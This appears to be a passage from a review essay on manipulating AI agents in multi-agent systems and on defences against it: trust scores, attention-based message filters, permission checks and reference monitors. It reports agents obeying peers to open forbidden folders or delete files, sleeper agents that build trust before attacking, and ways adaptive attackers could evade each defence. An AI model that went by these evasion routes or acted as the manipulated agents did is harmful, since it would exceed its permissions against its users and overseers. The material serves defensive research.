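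Some direct evidence supports training for helpfulness as an explanation. Wang cites research in which training on human preferences made models give way more to repeated objections, while larger scale and training in reasoning made them more resistant. But if helpfulness training were the whole explanation, the model would have given way to the CFO, and Check Point's agent would have given way to insistent teammates. Developers also train models to resist manipulation, and an open appeal may trigger that training. Some models in Meincke's study noted in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. Teammates who quietly change course make no appeal, so the model has less to recognise. This would explain the Check Point results, but nobody has tested it. People also sometimes resist more when they feel pushed, so the backfiring is not clearly a difference between models and people.

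The remaining explanation is that a language model continues the text in its context, so earlier compliance in a conversation may lead to more compliance, and earlier refusal to more refusal. The large effect of commitment fits this explanation well. So does a finding that Jordan cites from multilingual safety tests, in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% in conversations that opened with a refusal. That comparison is only a correlation, since a model may refuse first in the cases where it would have refused later anyway. But other researchers have inserted invented refusals into the context and also found that attacks succeeded less often.

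Simple repetition does not explain all the results. If it did, answering a harmless question would have made the next answer more likely, but it became less likely on all nine of Jordan's models. Refusing an unrelated request also made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more compliant. Jordan proposes that a model continues the policy its last reply implied. A model that refused to call a ranking objectively correct can still offer a hedged opinion without contradicting itself, whereas a refusal to write a harmful script also covers a shorter version of the script. This accounts for the difference between opinions and usable content, though Jordan inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not manipulate the reasons they gave.

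The commitment result shows how the same behaviour can have different causes. Self-perception theory explains the foot-in-the-door effect by what people conclude about themselves from something they freely chose to do. Jordan reports that Meincke and colleagues wrote the model's first, compliant answer for it, so the model had chosen nothing, yet its later compliance still rose. A useful next test would keep that first answer word for word and attribute it either to the model or to another assistant. If the effect were equally strong in both cases, it would depend on the content of the context and not on whether the model appeared to have given the answer itself.

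The human literature is still useful for deciding which weaknesses to look for, because a cue can be dangerous regardless of why it works. But it is a poor basis for predicting results that nobody has measured. For example, an earlier request still influenced the residents of Palo Alto two weeks later, even when a different person made the new request. A model that merely continues its context should show no such effect once the earlier exchange is no longer in that context.

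### Copies, memory and outside checks

A scammer has to win over each victim separately, which is why romance-baiting operations employ so many people. The same language model may run in thousands of agents at once, so an attack that works on one has a good chance of working on others with similar instructions. An attacker can also rehearse on a private copy without alerting anyone. Even a weak attack becomes useful when it is easy to repeat. If each attempt on a fresh copy has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 87%. Copying also helps the developer, who can correct a weakness in every agent by updating one model, whereas a company has to train its clerks individually.

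Agreement among copies of one model is also less informative than agreement among people. When eight human colleagues independently decide that a rule no longer applies, they may have good reason, since their different experience might have led them to notice different things. Eight agents running on one model are likely to make the same mistake for the same reason, so an agent that counts their reversals as eight separate judgements overestimates the evidence.

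People and agents also differ in memory. A person who has turned down a suspicious request usually remembers it and is warier next time. An agent that starts a new conversation may remember nothing unless its software stores a record, as the researcher who posed as an agent's owner found when she moved to a fresh private channel. A reset erases both misplaced trust and well-founded suspicion, so whether it helps depends on which the agent had built up. Resets also let researchers put the same request to the same model hundreds of times with one cue changed. They can't do this with a person, because hearing the request once can change how the person responds to it later.

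The last difference is access to the world outside the conversation. A clerk with doubts about new bank details can telephone the supplier on a number from an old contract, or walk down the corridor and ask a colleague. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study could talk to one another. An agent can use only the channels its developer has connected, and an attacker may control some of them. The agent often cannot tell from inside the conversation which channels are independent of the attacker.

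Agents also have to use the reporting channels available to them. Check Point's agent could always report that it was blocked and ask for help, but when eight teammates changed course, it left the folder closed in only 2% of runs.

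## Defences that keep trust apart from permission

Check Point's agent could open the forbidden folder because only its own judgement restrained it. Shi and colleagues describe a trust-authorisation mismatch between the varying reliability of messages and an agent's fixed permissions, and developers can address either side. One approach aims to improve the agent's judgement by estimating reliability better and acting on the estimate. The other limits the harm from a bad judgement by tying each permission to something that a persuasive peer cannot influence, such as a record of what the user has approved.

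A hard test for both remedies is a patient attacker, who behaves well until the one request that matters.

### A trust score that changes with behaviour

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, propose a defence against sleeper agents, which work normally and build up trust before they attack. DynaTrust treats a multi-agent system as a graph in which the agents are points and the permitted lines of communication are links. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1, the maximum. When one agent sends another an instruction, the software does the following:

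1. It has a small language model screen the instruction. If the model is confident that the instruction is harmless, the software delivers it at once.
2. Otherwise, it picks a jury of agents with relevant roles and good trust scores. Each juror rates the risk from 0 to 1 and states its confidence. A rating above 0.85 counts as a vote to block.
3. It weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its confidence, then delivers or blocks the instruction.
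4. It raises the sender's trust score slightly after a safe instruction and lowers it sharply after an unsafe one.
5. If the score falls below 0.3, it cuts the sender's links and puts a fresh copy in its place, without the old memory.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on four agent frameworks and five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The agents wrote code together, and about one task in six contained a malicious instruction.

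| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolating an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

DynaTrust therefore blocked almost as many attacks as the strict rule and did much less damage to ordinary work. Its success came mainly from parts of the system other than the changing trust score. When Li and colleagues switched off the score updates and kept everything else, the system still blocked about 80% of attacks on average. The updates raised that figure by about 12 percentage points and cut false alarms by nearly two-thirds.

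The score works much like the beta reputation score, except that unsafe instructions count for more than safe ones. A long good record therefore still delays a patient attacker's isolation. If an unsafe instruction counts ten times as much as a safe one, and we ignore the starting values, it takes 3 unsafe instructions to bring the score below 0.3 after 10 safe ones, and 24 after 100 safe ones.

In a 100-turn case study, the sleeper agent attacked at turns 7 and 34, and its score recovered somewhat each time. The software did not isolate it until turn 69, when the score had reached 0.226. The screening may have stopped individual attacks in the meantime, but the prospect of later isolation doesn't deter an attacker that needs only one success.

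The defence then depends on whether the screening recognises the decisive instruction. The malicious instructions in the experiments came from patterns in AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. A request to publish a finished brief is wrong only because the user hasn't approved it, and DynaTrust's screening looks for malicious intent, not missing approval. A patient attacker may also sit on the jury, where its good record gives its vote extra weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a group of malicious agents could get past the jury by supporting one another.

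### Reading trust from a model's attention

In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) judge messages by their content, checking for six faults: factual errors, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor writing. They are not the team behind the SEA benchmark.

Their detector uses attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. The researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages, each with at most one of the six faults, and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Faulty messages tended to draw more attention, and different faults activated different heads. The researchers then trained a simple classifier for each fault on these attention patterns. The system delivers a message only if all six fault scores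 stay below their thresholds. If the score for factual errors falls in an uncertain range, another model checks the claim with a Google search.

Computing the attention scores took 0.41 seconds per message, while asking GPT-4o to rate the same qualities took 11.71 seconds. The scores were also more accurate. In the main experiments, they caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, while GPT-4o's ratings caught 50% to 68%. One attack intercepted messages to make the whole group refuse its task. On physics questions, in a group where every agent could talk to every other, the filter reduced that attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%.

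The system also keeps a record of each agent and removes it if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries had a fault. This rule caught every attacker in the experiments and removed no honest agent, but those attackers misbehaved throughout. An attacker could send 16 bad messages in 20 without exceeding the limit.

He and colleagues argue that if an attacker behaved well at first and later turned malicious, the message filter would then catch it, but they did not test this. None of the six faults concerns permission, so an accurate and well-written request to publish the event brief could pass without the user's approval. If the peer falsely claimed that the user had approved, the filter could detect this only by checking what the user had actually approved, which a web search would not find.

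### Combining scores so that one weakness counts

An agent may be pleasant to work with and still give wrong information. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, try to stop a good score in one area from hiding a bad one in another. Their software scores an agent on five layers, which cover the accuracy of its claims, its behaviour, how well it keeps to its role, its accountability to others and its compliance with institutional rules. It then combines the scores with a generalised mean:

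$$\Phi_p = \left(\sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, T_\ell^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *T* is the score on each layer, α is the weight of that layer (the weights add up to 1), and *p* determines how much low scores count. Suppose an agent has work scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with equal weights:

| Value of *p* | Name | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.67 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.42 |
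| −6 | (the value in the paper's simulation) | 0.24 |
| Towards −∞ | Weakest link | 0.20 |

The agent has a capability, such as access to a tool, only while its combined score and its scores on certain layers are above set thresholds. The software recalculates the scores after every step and withdraws the capability if one falls below its threshold. At the simulation's threshold of 0.55, an agent with these scores would keep its access under the arithmetic mean and lose it under the others.

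Before combining the scores, the software also lowers any score that depends on a weak layer, so friendly behaviour counts for less when the agent's claims are unreliable. For example, if behaviour depends on accuracy with a strength of 0.5, an accuracy score of 0.2 reduces a behaviour score of 0.9 to 0.54.

Nipu and colleagues tested the method in a numerical simulation without any language models. At step 80, an agent began giving false information while remaining cooperative, and its chance of passing an accuracy check fell from about 90% to 30%. The software withdrew its capability after 3.1 steps on average. A rule based only on behaviour would never have withdrawn it. The researchers say this avoids the pattern in *The Trust Paradox*, where higher trust led to more exposure.

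The quick reaction might also have cut off an honest agent after a short run of ordinary failures. Failures count three times as much as successes in the simulation, so an honest agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75. Under the same rule, three steps of the attack lower the accuracy score only from about 0.75 to 0.68 on average. The combined score was therefore probably close to the threshold before the attack began.

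The simulated attacker was also easy to detect because it repeatedly failed accuracy checks. Nipu and colleagues assume that every layer has a check that reveals something about the agent's true reliability. A patient attacker passes those checks. If all its scores are 0.9 when it makes the decisive request, its combined score is 0.9 whatever the value of *p*. The harmonic mean and the weakest-link rule help only if a check has already given the attacker a low score.

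Trust scores are still useful for withdrawing permissions, even if they are a poor basis for granting them. A developer could let an agent act only if the user has granted the permission and the agent's score is high enough. The patient attacker's good record would then let it do only what the user had already allowed.

### Source, necessity and authorisation

Xu and colleagues, who devised the Earn-then-Exploit attack, also proposed a defence that ignores how helpful or trustworthy a website has been. In action-authorisation separation, the company lists its sensitive operations, and the agent asks three questions before it performs one of them:

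1. **Source:** Did the action originate with the user or a system rule, or has the user explicitly endorsed it in the current conversation?
2. **Necessity:** Is it true that no safe route would reach the goal without this action?
3. **Authorisation:** Does the company's permission table allow whoever originated the action to perform this type of operation? The table forbids anything it does not list.

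The agent may proceed only if all three answers are yes. Otherwise it takes a safe route or, if there is none, reports that it cannot continue.

The connector marketplace from the earlier attack fails every test. The instruction to load a package of rules came from the marketplace, not the user. The connector already worked without the package, and under the permission table, an outside marketplace had no right to change the order system.

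Xu and colleagues repeated all 56 attacks with this defence and four others. Of those four, instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by source, and verifiable credentials check names and identifiers against a trusted registry. CaMeL labels data by origin and limits which data can influence an action, while StruQ separates instructions from information.

| Defence | Attack success, ZCode | Attack success, Codex | Tasks completed, ZCode | Tasks completed, Codex |
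|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Instruction hierarchy | 17.9% | 12.5% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Verifiable credentials | 12.5% | 17.9% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| CaMeL | 14.3% | 0% | 94.6% | 83.9% |
| StruQ | 21.4% | 8.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% |
| Action-authorisation separation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers rewrote all four of the other defences as prompts, so the table does not show that they are worse in their original form. CaMeL normally enforces its limits in software around the model, and StruQ normally trains the model to keep instructions and data apart. Action-authorisation separation was also a prompt, which contained the list of operations and the permission table. The agent carried out its own checks, so nothing would have stopped it if it had answered one of the questions wrongly. Even with no successful attacks in 56 environments, the true success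 rate for each agent could be as high as about 5%.

The tasks suited this defence particularly well because every one had a safe route, so a correct answer to the necessity question alone would have stopped every attack. Xu and colleagues did not remove the questions one at a time to see which mattered. The defence would face a harder case if a venue really did withhold its floor plan until somebody paid a deposit, because the payment would pass the necessity check and only the other two questions could stop it.

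The 100% completion rate needs similar caution, because no task required a legitimate sensitive operation. An agent that refused every sensitive operation would have scored just as well. The rule could also block actions the user wants. For example, a user might approve paid express delivery of a document when free delivery would also get it there. The action has the right source and the user's permission, but it fails the necessity check unless the stated goal includes speed.

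### Showing an agent its evidence and its limits

Boots compared safeguards on tasks that included legitimate sensitive actions. Qwen3-4B, the small model also used in the test of appeals to an agreement, received a peer's messages in one of three ways. In all three, it could see what the user had permitted.

| What the agent received | Unauthorised requests under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
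|---|---|---|
| The basic version | 38 of 80 (47.5%) | 80 of 80 |
| Also the provenance of each claim, meaning the reports it came from | 61 of 80 (76.25%) | 80 of 80 |
| Also instructions to check evidence and permission, with the results of software checks on the evidence | 12 of 80 (15.0%) | 80 of 80 |

Checking evidence and permission together reduced unauthorised requests by 32.5 percentage points compared with the basic version. This is the better estimate of how much the combined checks would help a system without them. The reduction was 61 points compared with showing provenance, but that figure is larger because showing provenance did worse than the basic version.

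It is unclear why provenance increased the requests. A visible chain of sources might make a proposal look better supported, which might make the agent more likely to think it is permitted. Boots did not test this explanation, and another way of displaying the sources might have had a different effect.

The agents never marked an unsupported claim as verified in any of the three versions, so all of the improvement was in how they handled permission. Boots changed the instructions and the information together, so either could have caused the improvement. The software's results on the evidence may have contributed little, since the agents already handled evidence correctly.

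Half of the harmless tasks required the agent to request an action the user had approved, and it did so every time, so the safeguard did not work by making the agent refuse everything. The safeguard still failed in 27.5% of attacks on event briefs and 2.5% of attacks on resource briefs.

### A monitor outside the model

The gateway that blocked unapproved requests in Boots's experiments is a reference monitor, software that the agent cannot bypass and that checks every action before carrying it out. A peer may convince the agent that the user has approved publication, but the monitor checks only whether the user has granted permission.

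Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a two-part monitor for agents that can delete files. An admission check lets a record into the agent's memory only if the record carries a valid signature. A scope check allows a deletion only if the agent holds a token that covers the file.

The admission check rejected all 750 records that Leong had forged, altered, replayed or left unsigned. The scope check blocked all 83 attempts to delete something outside a token's scope. In 34 of these attempts, the path looked permitted but contained a link that led elsewhere, so checking only the path's text would have allowed them.

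Leong describes these tests as a check that the software works correctly, not an estimate of how well it would resist a determined attacker. The rejections follow from the monitor's rules, and the 750 admission trials ended before any language model ran. A separate set of 473 attacks on the monitor exposed one programming flaw, which Leong fixed. Leong has since withdrawn several claims made in the first version of the paper, including a statement that the code and data were public, so other researchers cannot yet repeat the tests.

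In another experiment, which gives some idea of the benefit to agents, software replaced unsigned content with a notice before the models could read it. Across 37 models in longer conversations, the rate of harmful deletion calls fell from 45.2% to 2.5%. A similar check would also have kept the invented conversations out of ElizaOS's memory, provided the attacker could not sign them.

This defence would not stop someone with a valid signature and a bad purpose. In 31 of 42 trials, a party that held a valid token got the agent to delete files within the token's scope. The monitor had no grounds to refuse, because the token was genuine and covered the files. Zhu and colleagues found the same limit when a compromised manager validly approved a false claim. Hardy's capabilities do not help either, because they prevent people from borrowing someone else's authority, and these parties misused their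 own.

Narrower tokens reduce the damage a manipulated agent can do. A token that permits a single deletion of a named file puts only that file at risk, rather than every file in the folder. But somebody then has to decide, file by file, what the agent may delete.

### What the protection costs

False alarms accumulate as work passes between agents. The attention-based filter flagged 7% to 10% of messages in tasks that the agents went on to solve correctly. At a rate of 8%, a task with 10 messages has about a 57% chance of losing at least one, if false alarms are independent. In He and colleagues' experiments, the error rate on ordinary tasks rose by only 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. Those agents were mostly working on the same question, so others could often make up for a missing message. In a workflow where only one agent has the floor plan, the other agents cannot supply it if that agent's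 message is blocked.

Human approval avoids some of these errors but takes people's time. Xu and colleagues recommend a second confirmation for sensitive actions that send something outside the company. If a company's agents take 1,000 such actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, reviewing them takes more than eight hours. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of legitimate requests may also stop reading them closely, and invoice fraudsters already know how to exploit that.

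The reviewer also needs to see exactly what they are approving. If an agent summarises its own request, the summary may omit that a claim is unverified, as happened in Hu's chains of memory notes. Software can instead show the exact recipient, amount or document, and then ensure that the agent carries out only the approved action. An agent's memory of receiving approval should not count as proof, because the false memories that Patlan and colleagues planted included approvals.

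A monitor also needs permissions that are precise enough to check. The instruction "Prepare an event brief" leaves unclear whether the agent may email the venue, share the guest list or pay for a floor plan. The permission table in action-authorisation separation records who may perform which type of operation. One of the 56 attacks was a request to send a travel company a letter, in the finance department's name, confirming an advance payment. A table that allowed the user's agent to send letters would permit this letter as well as an ordinary enquiry.

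More detailed rules can help. Boots recommends checking the operation, its details, the agent performing it and any conditions against what the user granted. Software can easily enforce a rule that payments may go only to three named suppliers and may not exceed $500, but it cannot reliably enforce a rule that the agent may pay for whatever the event reasonably needs, because "reasonably" has to be interpreted. If a language model interprets it, a peer can try to persuade that model.

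Detailed rules also take work to write and keep up to date. If they are too strict, agents will keep stopping to ask for approval, and users may respond by granting broad permissions in advance. The monitor would then provide little protection, even though it enforced those permissions perfectly.

### Attackers who adapt

In all of these studies, the defence's designers also designed its test, and few of the attackers tried to get around the defence. DynaTrust was tested against malicious instructions adapted from an existing collection, and the attention-based filter against four published attacks that predated it. The trust-gating study simulated an attacker that followed a fixed pattern. Xu and colleagues reused their original attack pages without rewriting them for an agent that asks about source, necessity and authorisation.

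An attacker could build a close copy of He and colleagues' filter, because it runs on an openly available model and the researchers posted links to their data and code. The attacker could then try out different messages on the copy and send only those that pass. He and colleagues argue that an attacker could not practise against the filter because it sits inside the multi-agent system, but an attacker could start practising on a copy without access to the real one. This would be less reliable where real systems differ from the copy, as they may.

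An attacker might adapt to action-authorisation separation by making the harmful step truly necessary, for example by first leading the agent to set up its work so that no safe route remains. The attacker would still need the action to pass as the user's own. An agent that judges the source of an action by reading its context could wrongly attribute it to the user, since Ye and colleagues found that models often identify a source by its style.

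In Leong, the effectiveness of prompt-based defences varied from model to model, and an attacker who adapted could defeat them on vulnerable models. Rewording a request to avoid suspicious keywords also worked. Warning a model about false claims of authority may not be enough either, because all ten models in one test deleted files after a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority.

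The scoring rule can also hide a successful adaptation. In another of Leong's experiments, models tried to delete the protected folder in 1.21% of trials, but the rule set in advance did not count attempts to delete a larger folder that contained it. Including those attempts raised the rate to 12.9%, and including every attempted deletion raised it to 20.2%. Leong chose the 12.9% measure after seeing the data, so it is less trustworthy as a statistic, but deleting the larger folder would still have destroyed the protected files.

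A reference monitor is less exposed to this problem, because rewording a message does not change whether a signature is valid or a file is within scope. An attacker has to find a programming flaw, obtain a token, or persuade someone who already holds one.
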